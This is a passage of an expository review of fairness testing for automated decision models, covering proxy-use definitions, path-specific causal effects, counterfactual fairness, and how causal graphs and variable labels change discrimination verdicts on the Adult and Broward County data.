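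In the town, the association between race and living in the north is 0.16. The lender who looks only at income gives the postcode an influence of zero, so the test does not flag the postcode at any influence threshold above zero. Income has an association with race of 0.06 but an influence of 0.5, so whether the test flags it depends on where the tester sets the association threshold. If the lender also required two years at the same bank, and equal shares of both groups met this condition, the test would not flag the requirement however many applicants it excluded, because its association with race would be zero.

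Datta and colleagues leave it to a person, whom they call a normative judgment oracle, to decide whether a flagged step is discrimination. They trained a decision tree on census data with sex removed, and its first question was about relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Most people would probably call that an unacceptable proxy. In a tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the first question was whether the applicant had a job. That question had an association of 0.020 with sex, compared with 0.005 for the tree as a whole, but a lender might have a good reason to ask it.

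Their repair replaces parts of the program with constants until no unacceptable step exceeds both thresholds. In the census tree, it kept the relationship question but removed a later question about education. This greatly reduced the relationship question's influence on the result.

Tschantz gives an example where the definition seems to flag the wrong feature. A gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, and a model predicts which exit of the building a member will want to leave by. The locker room is a perfect proxy for sex and it changes the prediction, so this counts as proxy use. But the locker room helps predict the exit for an obvious reason that has nothing to do with sex. Tschantz makes a similar point about a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, whose result is associated with race but predicts the disease for biological reasons. Tschantz describes one alternative definition,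 under which a feature is a proxy only if the sensitive attribute predicts the outcome better than the feature does. The genetic test would then not count as a proxy, provided that the gene predicts the disease better than race does.

The result can also depend on how a programmer writes the model. If a program adds a term for living in the north to an applicant's score and then subtracts it again, the postcode has no effect on anyone's decision. But replacing only one term would change the score, so the program could still count as proxy use under the definition. Datta and colleagues based their definition on code because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs could have all four properties they wanted. They acknowledge that someone could write a program to evade their test. Their implementation can also miss many weak proxies that matter only together,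 and it doesn't cover deep neural networks.

### People who do not exist

A more basic problem with all these experiments is that changing one value and holding the rest fixed can produce a person who does not exist. If a tester changes a married man's sex in the census data, the result is a female husband. Themis, which draws every value separately, can produce a husband who has never married. The model will still produce an output for such a person, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible one.

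*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) shows why this matters with an example about age and income. In an extreme version of the example, half of a lender's applicants are young with low incomes and the other half are older with high incomes. One model approves everyone with a high income, and another approves everyone who is older. The two models make the same decision about every real applicant, but randomising income changes the first model's decision half the time and never changes the second's.

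Standard training rewards accuracy on real applicants, so it does not favor either model. A tester could find that income has a large influence one month and none the next, after the model is retrained, even though nobody's decision changed.

Sen and colleagues also prove a general result. Suppose that real applicants fall in some region of the data with probability at most ε, and that randomising a feature moves a share γ of people into it from outside. Then for any model, some model that disagrees with it on at most a share ε of real applicants gives the feature an influence of at least γ/2, and some such model gives it an influence of at most 1 − γ/2. These bounds are loose, since a single model with an influence of 0.5 satisfies both. The age and income example shows the problem more clearly than the theorem.

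Tests on unusual people can still be useful. The second model does use age, and this will matter as soon as a young person with a high income applies. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that changing one of several correlated inputs may create unrepresentative people, but argue that testing only realistic ones can hide discrimination. A tester can reasonably include both realistic and unusual people, as long as they report how many of the altered decisions concern people who might plausibly apply.

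Openja and colleagues try to limit the problem by rejecting swaps that move a record too far from the original. This cap doesn't apply when the swapped features have only two values, so it wouldn't stop a tester from creating the female husband. The cap is also based on how far a record has moved, which is weak evidence of whether anyone like that exists.

Sen and colleagues propose asking an expert to label the unusual cases, adding them to the training data and retraining. They prove that if two models disagree on a share ε₁ of real people and a share ε₂ of the altered ones, the feature's influence in the two models differs by at most ε₁ + ε₂. In their experiments, retraining brought a model's influences close to those of the labeller. However, the labeller was another model, which can label any case, whereas a loan officer might struggle to decide on a loan for an applicant listed as both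 female and a husband.

Two other remedies avoid changing a single value in isolation. The matching oracle compares people with counterparts in the other group, while causal methods let other features respond to the change. Causal methods can reverse the conclusion about a feature, as in the earlier example of moving a family instead of editing the postcode on its form. Tschantz also describes the opposite case, in which a model adds two features together and a rise in the first causes an equal fall in the second. Changing only the first alters the output, but the output stays the same if the second can respond. The tester needs a causal graph to work out which features would respond and by how much.

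## Measuring the effect carried by a causal path

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, use a causal graph to divide the gap between two groups according to how it arises. In their example, a loan decision, race affects postcode, income and the loan itself, while postcode and income each affect the loan. Race can therefore reach the loan along three paths:

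- Race → loan is direct discrimination, because the lender reacts to race itself.
- Race → postcode → loan is indirect discrimination, because they assume the lender has no good reason to use the postcode.
- Race → income → loan is explained, because they think a lender may reasonably refuse someone with a low income.

Postcode and income occupy the same position in this graph. They differ because the tester judges that a lender may use income but not postcode. Zhang and colleagues call a feature like postcode a redlining attribute, after the old practice of refusing loans to whole districts. A plainer term is "unjustified feature". The path oracle treats such a feature as biased if the paths through it carry a large enough effect from the sensitive attribute to the decision.

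### Changing race along one path

The total causal effect compares the approval rate if everyone belonged to one group with the rate if everyone belonged to the other:

total effect = P(loan | do(first group)) − P(loan | do(second group))

Here, the features that depend on race all respond to the change. For a path-specific effect, the change travels only along the chosen paths, and everything else behaves as if race had stayed the same:

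path-specific effect = P(loan | do(first group), along the chosen paths only) − P(loan | do(second group))

To find the direct effect, imagine that the lender receives the second group's applications, with their real postcodes and incomes, but believes that they come from the first group. In the loan graph, this gives

direct effect = Σ P(loan | first group, postcode, income) × P(postcode | second group) × P(income | second group) − P(loan | second group)

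The sum runs over every combination of postcode and income. For the indirect effect, the lender knows which group the applicants belong to and they keep their incomes, but they get the first group's postcodes:

indirect effect = Σ P(loan | second group, postcode, income) × P(postcode | first group) × P(income | second group) − P(loan | second group)

In a larger graph, the tester uses the first group's probabilities for a feature that race affects directly if that feature is the first step after race on a chosen path, and the second group's probabilities otherwise. Later features then depend on the ones before them.

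The earlier lender approves only people who live in the north of the town and earn enough, which is 56% of the first group and 6% of the second. The direct effect of race is zero because the lender never uses race. If the second group had the first group's postcodes, 80% of them would live in the north and the lender would approve 24% (0.8 × 30%), so the indirect effect through postcode is 18 points.

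A path can also run through a feature that the lender doesn't use. If living in the north led to better-paid jobs, as in the earlier example of moving a family, the path race → postcode → income → loan would count as indirect discrimination even if the lender looked only at income.

### When the total effect is just the gap

Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, because it is an inherent part of a person. This has a large consequence. If race has no causes in the graph, no common cause can link it to the loan, so setting race gives the same approval rates as observing it. The total effect is then

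P(loan | first group) − P(loan | second group)

This is the gap in approval rates, which a tester can calculate without a graph. Zhang and colleagues point out the equality, and *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) proves the corresponding result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Under this assumption, causal and statistical analyses give the same size for the gap, and the causal analysis only adds a way to divide it among the paths. A tester who considers every path unfair will get the same answer as one who requires statistical parity.

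The equality fails when the sensitive attribute has a cause that also affects the decision. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives an example where the sensitive attribute is a past conviction, which some American states forbid employers to hold against applicants. In its invented data, nearly all the men and hardly any of the women have a conviction, and the employer prefers men. The employer hires 5.95% of people with a conviction and 5.15% of people without one, so it seems to slightly favour people with convictions. But its preference for men hides a strong preference for people without convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without.

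The assumption is more plausible for sex than for race. Parents' race affects a child's race and may also affect the family's wealth and address. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, suggest treating a cause like the mother's race as a sensitive attribute too.

### Why the parts need not add up

The total effect in the town is 50 points, but the postcode path carries 18 and the income path only 8. The table shows what happens if one group gets the other group's postcodes, incomes or both.

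| What changes | Second group (6% approved) | First group (56% approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Postcodes only | 24%, a gain of 18 points | 14%, a loss of 42 points |
| Incomes only | 14%, a gain of 8 points | 24%, a loss of 32 points |
| Both | 56%, a gain of 50 points | 6%, a loss of 50 points |

The separate effects add up to 26 points if we start from the second group and 74 if we start from the first. This lender requires both a northern address and a good income, so a northern address helps only people who already earn enough. The 24 points missing from the second group's total come from people who need both a new address and a higher income.

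The same thing can happen between the direct path and all the indirect paths together. For a graph where every indirect path counts as unfair, the formulas of Wu and colleagues leave a remainder of

Σ (direct advantage at each combination of features) × (difference in how common that combination is in the two groups)

The remainder is zero if the lender gives the first group the same advantage regardless of their other features. For instance, if the lender favours them only when they have high incomes, the remainder usually isn't zero.

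Nabi and Shpitser use a different convention that makes the parts add up, by measuring the second change after making the first. In the town, changing the second group's postcodes adds 18 points, and then changing their incomes adds another 32, which makes 50. If the incomes change first, they account for 8 points and the postcodes for 42. The total is now right, but the postcode's share depends on the order. (The randomising test in the previous section gave the postcode 30 points, which is halfway between 18 and 42.)

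### From a data set to a verdict

The discovery algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes a table of past decisions, a sensitive attribute, a list of unjustified features and a threshold. It works as follows:

1. It learns a causal graph from the table and estimates how the probabilities of each column depend on its direct causes.
2. It finds which features affected by the sensitive attribute lead to the decision through an unjustified feature. To do this, it checks whether one column lies downstream of another, because listing every path could take exponentially long.
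3. It calculates the direct and indirect effects.
4. It reports discrimination of either kind if the effect is above the threshold.

It then repeats the calculation with the groups swapped, in case the discrimination runs the other way.

Zhang and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, "depending on the law", and use 0.05 in their experiments. They say that the British sex discrimination legislation of 1975 sets a 5% difference, but the definitions in the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* as passed contain no such figure. Under the Act, an employer discriminated directly by treating a woman less favourably, by any amount, on the ground of her sex. For indirect discrimination, the proportion of women who could comply with a requirement had to be "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, and the employer could still try to justify the requirement.

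The choice of starting group can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose only 8% of the second group earned enough for a loan. Giving them the first group's postcodes would then raise their approval rate by only 4.8 points, so the algorithm would report no indirect discrimination. Giving the first group the second group's postcodes would still lower their approval rate by 42 points, but the swapped calculation doesn't catch this because only a gain above the threshold counts as discrimination. The lender's postcode rule hasn't changed, but it now passes because the second group is poorer.

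*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a stricter definition that avoids this problem. The definition starts from each person's actual race and requires the group's average decision to stay the same when race is changed to any other race along the chosen path.

### Results from two censuses

Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm on Adult, the American census dataset used in the earlier experiments, and on the Dutch census of 2001. In both, they treated sex as the sensitive attribute and marital status as the unjustified feature.

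| Data set | Outcome | Direct effect | Indirect effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Dutch census | Occupation | 0.220 | 0.001 |

They conclude that the Adult data shows significant indirect discrimination against women but no direct discrimination, and that the Dutch data shows the reverse. So the same feature counts as biased in one country's data but harmless in the other's.

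The figure of 0.175 means that the share of women with a high income would rise by 17.5 percentage points if women had men's pattern of marital status and the features that depend on it changed accordingly. It includes any effect that marital status has on income through working hours or occupation. It excludes effects of sex on hours or occupation that do not pass through marital status, because Zhang and colleagues treat those as explained.

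If employers kept women out of well-paid occupations, that effect would run through occupation and count as explained, so 0.025 doesn't prove that employers treated women almost equally. The data also can't show who discriminated, because no single person or company decided these incomes.

The Dutch direct effect of 0.220 doesn't prove direct discrimination either. An effect that runs through something the census didn't record, such as field of study, counts as direct because the graph doesn't include that variable. Zhang and colleagues also reduced each Adult column, and age in the Dutch data, to two values to keep the calculation manageable. If men and women grouped under the same value still differ on the original column, the measured direct effect can include some of that difference.

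Zhang and colleagues report 65,123 rows in the Adult data set, but Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) lists 48,842 people, including 16,281 in the test set. The difference is exactly the size of the test set, so Zhang and colleagues probably counted it twice. This makes the data set look larger than it is, but is unlikely to have changed the measured effects much if the test set resembles the rest of the data.

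Later studies by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa also treat the direct path and the paths through marital status as unfair in Adult, as does *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023). The later work cites the earlier for this choice, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about marital status.

### Whether a repair survives training

Zhang and colleagues also built a method for repairing the data. It leaves the features unchanged and alters how the probability of a favourable outcome depends on them, only as much as needed to bring both effects within the threshold. It then generates a new data set from the altered probabilities.

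They compared this with three other repairs on Adult. Disparate Impact Remover, the method from the LTDD comparison, adjusts features. Local massaging changes some of the recorded outcomes, and local preferential sampling changes how often some rows appear. They trained a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes) and a decision tree on each repaired data set, and measured the indirect effect again in the predictions.

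| Repair | Repaired training data | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based repair | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.050 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| Local massaging | 0.288 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Local preferential sampling | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

After Disparate Impact Remover repaired the training data, the data met the threshold, but the indirect effect in the predictions was almost as large as in the original data. A tester who checked only the repaired data would have missed this. Zhang and colleagues describe repairing only the training data, so the models probably had to make predictions from unrepaired features.

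The path-based repair gave about 80.5% accuracy, compared with about 81.4% for Disparate Impact Remover and under 77% for the other two. It did best on the indirect effect, which is unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues designed it to reduce the quantity they used to judge it. Still, it passed on the test data as well as on the data it had altered.

Nabi and Shpitser object that the repair gives no guarantee for new applicants, whose data are unrepaired. The objection seems stronger against methods that alter features than against this one, which changes only how outcomes depend on them. But a classifier that turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can enlarge a small effect.

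Their own method limits the path-specific effect during training. They tested it on criminal records from Broward County, treating the direct path from race to predicted reoffending as unfair but allowing the path through prior convictions. Without a limit, changing race along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this multiplier between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while removing race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

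### The recanting witness

Even with a correct graph and unlimited data, a tester can't always calculate a path-specific effect. Suppose race affects which school people attend, and the school affects both where they later live and what they earn. The tester wants to measure the effect along race → school → postcode → loan, but treats the effect along race → school → income → loan as explained.

To calculate this effect, the tester has to give each person the postcode they would have had if they had attended the school they'd have gone to as a member of the other group. But their income must still reflect the school they really attended. The tester therefore needs to know both schools for the same person, but can observe only the one that person attended.

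Sometimes a chosen path leads from the sensitive attribute to a feature, such as the school, and from there both a chosen path and an excluded path lead to the decision. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call such a feature a recanting witness, because it has to respond to one value of the sensitive attribute along the chosen path and to a different value along the excluded path. They prove that even experiments can't determine the effect carried by the chosen paths in this case. If the pattern is absent and the graph has no hidden common causes, experiments can determine it.

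Their proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects. We can adapt it to the schools. Suppose two thirds of the first group and one third of the second attend a good school. Everyone from a good school lives in the north and earns enough, and nobody else lives in the north or earns enough. The lender approves anyone who lives in the north or earns enough, so it approves a third of the second group.

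Now consider two possibilities for what would have happened to the second group's schooling if they had belonged to the first:

- Everyone would have switched. The third at good schools would have attended bad ones, and the other two thirds would have attended good ones.
- The third at good schools would have stayed there, and half of the others would have joined them.

In both cases, two thirds would have attended good schools, so no experiment on groups of people can tell the cases apart. If everyone would have switched, each person would have either a northern postcode or a sufficient income, so the lender would approve all of them and the effect through the postcode would be 67 points. If the people at good schools would have stayed there, the lender would approve two thirds, and the effect would be 33 points. It is hard to believe that everyone would have switched, but ruling that out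 requires an assumption about individuals that isn't in the graph.

Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the weights on its arrows, so the tester doesn't need to know how the two versions of the same person's schooling are related.

When there is a recanting witness, Zhang and colleagues' repair removes arrows into the decision until the pattern disappears. In the school example, it would remove the arrow from postcode to loan, so the repaired lender would ignore postcodes, which seems sensible. But if postcode also affected income, the repair would remove the arrow from income to loan as well, even though the tester had allowed the lender to use income.

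Nabi and Shpitser call this approach "redefining success", because results from an altered graph needn't hold in the world that the original graph described. They suggest instead collecting more data if a hidden common cause is the obstacle, calculating limits on the effect, or measuring a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be determined from the data. In the school example, the larger set would include the income path too. The combined effect is a safe upper limit only if the extra paths change the outcome in the same direction as the unfair ones, since otherwise they could cancel out some of the unfair effect.

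### Counterfactual fairness

A path-specific effect is an average, so it can be zero even if a lender strongly favours half of a group and strongly harms the other half. Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition that applies to each person instead. A model is counterfactually fair if each person's prediction would have the same distribution had they belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

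A is the sensitive attribute, X the other features and Ŷ the prediction. Ŷ(a′) is what the model would have predicted if the person's attribute had been a′ instead of a. Both predictions are for the same person, whose real values are X = x and A = a.

The calculation takes three steps. Suppose that weekly hours follow the equation

hours = 36 + 8 × sex + U

where sex is 0 for women and 1 for men, and U stands for everything else about the person. For a woman who works 42 hours, the tester first infers that her U is 6. The next step is to set her sex to 1 while keeping U the same. The equation then gives 50 hours. Finally, the tester runs the model on both versions of her.

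A model that scores people by their hours fails the test because 42 and 50 hours get different scores, while a model that uses only U passes. U is what remains after LTDD's subtraction, so a correlation repair can also produce a counterfactually fair model if the equation is true. Kusner and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction in one version of their method, which they tried on law-school data.

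This is different from the flipping test, where the tester changes the woman's sex but leaves her at 42 hours. Some surveys don't clearly distinguish the two. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as requiring the same decision "provided all other attributes remain constant", and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) uses a similar phrase. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what doesn't depend on the sensitive attribute. Under the surveys' wording, a model that scored people by hours alone would pass.

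Counterfactual fairness also counts every path by default, whereas Zhang and colleagues count only those they consider unfair. The lender that looks only at income approves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. It passes under the path oracle because the whole gap comes through income. But it isn't counterfactually fair, because at least 40% of the second group were refused a loan they would have got if they had belonged to the first group and earned more as a result.

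Kusner and colleagues offer a variant that exempts some paths. They illustrate it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women tended to apply for more competitive courses. If applicants choose their course freely, the university may use that choice, and only the remaining effect of sex counts as unfair. This variant is close to the path oracle, and it also depends on someone deciding which paths to exempt.

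The simplest way to satisfy the original definition is to use only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. Kusner and colleagues admit that many problems have few or no such features. The alternative is to infer hidden qualities like U, which requires stronger assumptions.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any counterfactually fair model satisfies statistical parity (also called demographic parity). They also argue that a trivial change makes any model with statistical parity counterfactually fair. If they were right, a tester could compare approval rates instead of building a causal model.

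*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva, who co-wrote the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, agrees that it implies demographic parity in a simple case, where nothing causes the sensitive attribute and the model uses only background qualities unrelated to it. But demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness.

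For example, a model that scores people by how far their working hours are above the average for their own sex can give both groups the same distribution of scores. But a woman who works six hours more than the average woman might, as a man, have worked six hours less than the average man. Her score would then change, so the model wouldn't be counterfactually fair. The equation above rules this out by giving her the same U in both cases. But the population could look exactly the same if each person had one U as a woman and another as a man.

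Even a perfect experiment couldn't show which version is true, because it would record each person's hours as a woman or as a man, but never both. Kusner and colleagues had already accepted that the equations behind a counterfactual generally can't be tested, and that modellers should treat the untested parts as conjectures. A recanting witness creates a similar problem for path-specific effects. The loan graph has no such witness, so a tester can calculate the average effect through the postcode without knowing what would have happened to any individual.

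## Choosing the causal graph and the paths that count as unfair

The path oracle needs a causal graph and a list of unjustified features, and a tester can't get either from data alone. Several graphs can fit the same data, and people who agree on the graph can still disagree about which features a lender may use.

### Graphs that fit the same data

Take the lender that looks only at income, but suppose income is now related to address within each group. In the first group, 80% of people in the north and 30% of people in the south earn enough for a loan. In the second group, the shares are 70% and 20%. As before, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in the north, so the lender still approves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second.

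If living in the north helps people get well-paid jobs, the graph has an arrow from postcode to income. Giving the second group the first group's postcodes would then raise its approval rate from 30% to 60% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%), so the effect through the postcode is 30 percentage points. If people instead move north after they get well-paid jobs, the arrow runs from income to postcode. No path from race to the loan then passes through the postcode, so the effect through it is zero. The records would look the same in both cases, however many the tester collected.

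Data can show which way some arrows point. Suppose talent and family connections are unrelated in the population, and either can get a person a job. Among people with the job, those without talent will usually have connections, so the two are related within this group. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern means both arrows point towards the job. But if two columns are related overall and unrelated among people with the same value of a third, the third column might cause both, or it might lie on a path from either one to the other.

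Causal discovery algorithms search data for such patterns. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of columns and removes a link if the two columns test as independent given some set of the others. It then turns the remaining links into arrows where the test results determine a direction. FCI works similarly but allows for hidden common causes. GES compares whole graphs using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra arrows.

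Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, tried all three on 100,000 rows of synthetic data from a graph with seven arrows. Each algorithm directed four arrows correctly and left three undirected, and more data would not have helped. A fourth algorithm, LiNGAM, directed every arrow but got the graph wrong. LiNGAM assumes that the random noise in the data does not follow a bell curve, and it recovered the true graph only when that assumption held.

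### What a hidden common cause does

A hidden common cause can link two columns when neither affects the other. It can also hide direct discrimination. Suppose an employer promotes ordinary men but only exceptionally able women. Ability also raises pay there, but the data doesn't record it. To isolate the direct effect of sex on pay, a tester compares men and women in the same job grade. Among managers, this compares ordinary men with exceptional women. If they earn the same, the tester finds no direct effect, even though a man as able as those women would earn more than they do.

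### The graph behind the Adult result

The estimate that marital status carries an effect of 0.175 in the Adult census data depends on one causal graph, which Zhang and colleagues obtained with the PC algorithm. They reduced every column to two values, used a single significance level of 0.01, and imposed a time order in which no column could affect one from an earlier stage. Sex, age, race and native country came first, then education and marital status, then all other columns.

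This order rules out any effect of occupation or income on marriage. If well-paid men are more likely to marry, part of the association between marriage and income comes from income affecting marriage, and 0.175 is too high. The significance level matters because PC deletes a link if the evidence for it doesn't meet that level. Deleting the arrow from sex to income, for instance, makes the direct effect zero.

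Binkytė and colleagues also used a significance level of 0.01 and a three-stage time order on Adult, but with fewer columns. None of their three algorithms (PC, GES and FCI) drew an arrow from sex to income. In *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), PC and GES did draw that arrow on Adult, while FCI left the relationship unresolved. The disagreement would not have changed the earlier verdict on direct discrimination, because the estimated effect was below the threshold.

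The conclusion about indirect discrimination is much less stable. Binkytė and colleagues tried each possible direction for the edges that the algorithms had left undirected. In Adult, they treated age and marital status as unjustified features and education as justified. In the Broward County criminal records, they treated age and sex as unjustified and prior convictions as justified. Positive effects in the table mean a disadvantage for women or non-white defendants.

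| Data and sensitive attribute | Algorithm | Assumed directions | Effect through unjustified features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | PC or FCI | Sex affects age | 0.184 |
| Adult, sex | PC or FCI | Age affects sex | −0.003 |
| Adult, sex | GES | Age affects sex | 0.119 |
| Broward County, race | PC | Race affects age and sex | 0.096 |
| Broward County, race | PC | Age affects race, race affects sex | −0.064 |
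| Broward County, race | GES | Age affects race, race affects sex | 0 |

When the graph has age affecting sex, marital status is the only unjustified feature left on a path from sex to income. So −0.003 and 0.175 both estimate the sex discrimination that passes through marital status in Adult, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because Binkytė and colleagues treat a path as explained if it also passes through education.

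Some of these arrows are absurd, because nobody's age changes their race or sex. Race and age are probably related in the Broward County records because of whom the police arrest, and an arrow between them in either direction doesn't represent that. Binkytė and colleagues put race, sex and age in the same stage of their time order, which allowed arrows between them. Ruling out these arrows would narrow the range of answers, but the tester would be relying on common sense instead of the data.

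Experts can draw the graph instead, but it is hard to check. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) worked with a medical expert to draw a graph for 299 heart-failure patients in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*. Four algorithms each found between 6 and 10 of the expert's 27 links. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with the graph from the FCI algorithm, but the standard deviation with the expert's graph was over 39 percentage points, so the change of sign means little. The expert's graph also contained loops, which a causal graph should not have.

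Zanna and colleagues propose that testers attach a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim, listing the graphs they tried and what they left out. The card describes the claim as stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. This would at least stop testers from reporting that sex has no effect on income just because one graph lacks an arrow between them.

### Reporting a range

A tester who can't calculate an effect exactly can sometimes calculate limits on it. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this by sorting people into types. A yes-or-no decision can respond to a yes-or-no cause in only four ways: always be yes, always be no, match the cause or be its opposite. However complicated the hidden causes are, each person belongs to one of these four types. The data limits how common each type can be, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest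 and largest effects within those limits.

In the earlier schools example, the range would be 33 to 67 points, because the two possibilities described there are the extremes. The tester still doesn't know the exact effect, but even the low end of the range is far above a threshold of 5 points.

Wu and colleagues calculated ranges for eight groups of people in the Adult dataset, defined by age, education and marital status. At their threshold of 0.1, the ranges show unfairness for four groups and fairness for one, and leave three undecided. An earlier method left four undecided.

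Hidden common causes can make the ranges useless. In synthetic data with one hidden cause behind all the columns, the four ranges were each 100 points wide, as wide as they would be if the approval rate after the change could be anything from 0% to 100%. One ran from −45 to +55 points when the true effect was 15. The number of types also grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no decision can respond to four yes-or-no causes in 65,536 ways. The method takes the graph as given, so it doesn't help a tester who is unsure which way an arrow points.

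### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis assumes a hidden cause of a given strength and calculates how much the result would change. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies it to American law students. In the paper's graph, race affects both undergraduate grades and admission test scores, and grades also affect test scores. The model predicts law-school grades from the parts of these two features that race doesn't explain. It is counterfactually fair if the two parts are unrelated, but a hidden cause such as family support might affect both.

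They therefore assume a correlation between the two parts, refit the equations and work out what grades and scores each student would have had if they were of another race. Then they measure how much the original model's predictions change, and repeat the calculation for other correlations.

The average squared change rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster again. The pattern was similar in a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, which had three features instead of two. In both data sets, the fair model was less unfair than two ordinary models, however strong the hidden cause was.

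That comparison favours the fair model, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair model's, not by how much those predictions changed with race. The experiments also include only hidden causes that link features to each other, not ones shared by race and a feature. And an expert still has to decide how strong a correlation is plausible.

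### Selecting features without a graph

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid drawing the full graph. Their method needs only a list of admissible features, through which the sensitive attribute may affect the decision. It selects from the other features in two steps:

1. Keep a feature if it is independent of the sensitive attribute, given some set of admissible features (which can be empty).
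2. From the rest, keep a feature if it is independent of the outcome, given the admissible features and those kept in the first step.

Suppose race affects which type of loan people ask for, and the type alone determines how long the loan lasts. If the type is admissible, the length passes the first step, because it gives no further information about race once the lender knows the type.

The second step keeps features that are related to race but would not help a perfect classifier. Real classifiers aren't perfect, and Galhotra and colleagues found that several of these features contributed to their models' predictions, so their proof of fairness doesn't cover those models.

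A faster version tests features in groups and splits any group that fails. On the Adult dataset, it needed 23 tests instead of 125. On synthetic data with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, it wrongly dropped fewer than five features, while testing one feature at a time wrongly dropped about 47.

To measure fairness, they calculated how much information the predictions gave about the sensitive attribute once the admissible features were known. This was 0.01 on Adult, compared with 0.03 for the recorded outcomes, and 0.002 on German credit records, compared with 0.018. They report little loss of accuracy.

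Both versions assume that two columns are independent only if nothing in the graph would make them related. This assumption fails in the commuting example. Neither address alone reveals a person's group, so both pass the first step, but a model can identify everyone's group by combining them. Testing the two addresses together would reveal the problem, but the faster version would then split the pair, test each address alone and keep both.

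*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) offers a compromise, using a graph in which some edges have no direction. When the GES algorithm learned the graph from synthetic data, average unfairness was 0.084, compared with 0.264 for a model that used every feature. But the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.215 and 0.343 respectively.

### Resolving variables and proxies

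Even with the right graph, someone must decide which paths are unfair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to do this. A sceptic objects to every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, a feature that the attribute may legitimately influence. In the Berkeley admissions example, this could be the applicant's choice of course. Someone with the "benevolent viewpoint" accepts every path unless it passes through a feature labelled as a proxy, such as a name or a postcode.

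In this scheme, a proxy is a feature that should not affect the decision, so it is close to an unjustified feature. Admissible features play nearly the same role as resolving variables. The two viewpoints differ on features that nobody has labelled, which the sceptic considers suspect and the other side considers acceptable.

Researchers disagree on the labels. Galhotra and colleagues treat age as admissible in the Adult dataset, but Binkytė and colleagues treat it as unjustified. Zhang and colleagues think it's acceptable for a lender to use income, while Galhotra and colleagues leave income unlabelled in their loan example.

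Deleting a proxy doesn't always remove its influence. Suppose that living in the north adds £5,000 to a person's income, and the tester labels the postcode as a proxy. A model that uses only income still benefits northerners. In a linear model, Kilbertus and colleagues cancel this effect by scoring people on

income − (effect of postcode on income) × postcode

The lender therefore has to know the postcode to stop it from affecting the score. It also has to estimate the postcode's causal effect on income, which an ordinary regression can get wrong if race affects both.

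Agreeing on the labels may still not be enough. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two graphs that produce identical data, in which the best predictor always equals the same resolving variable. In one graph, the predictor uses that variable. In the other, it adds the sensitive attribute to a different feature and gets the same total. The predictor is fair by the sceptic's definition only in the first graph, but no test based on the data alone can distinguish the two graphs.

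### Income that discrimination has lowered

Suppose an employer pays a Black worker £26,000 for a job that would pay a white worker £30,000. A lender that considers only income refuses the Black worker a loan. Whether the lender passes a causal fairness test depends entirely on whether the tester counts the path from race through income to the loan decision as unfair.

| Label on income | Verdict on the lender |
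|---|---|
| Resolving or admissible | Passes |
| No label, sceptic's view | Fails |
| No label, benevolent view | Passes |
| Proxy | Fails |

Classifying income as a resolving variable leaves the employer's discrimination out of the lender's audit, but classifying it as a proxy prevents the lender from considering whether people earn enough to repay.

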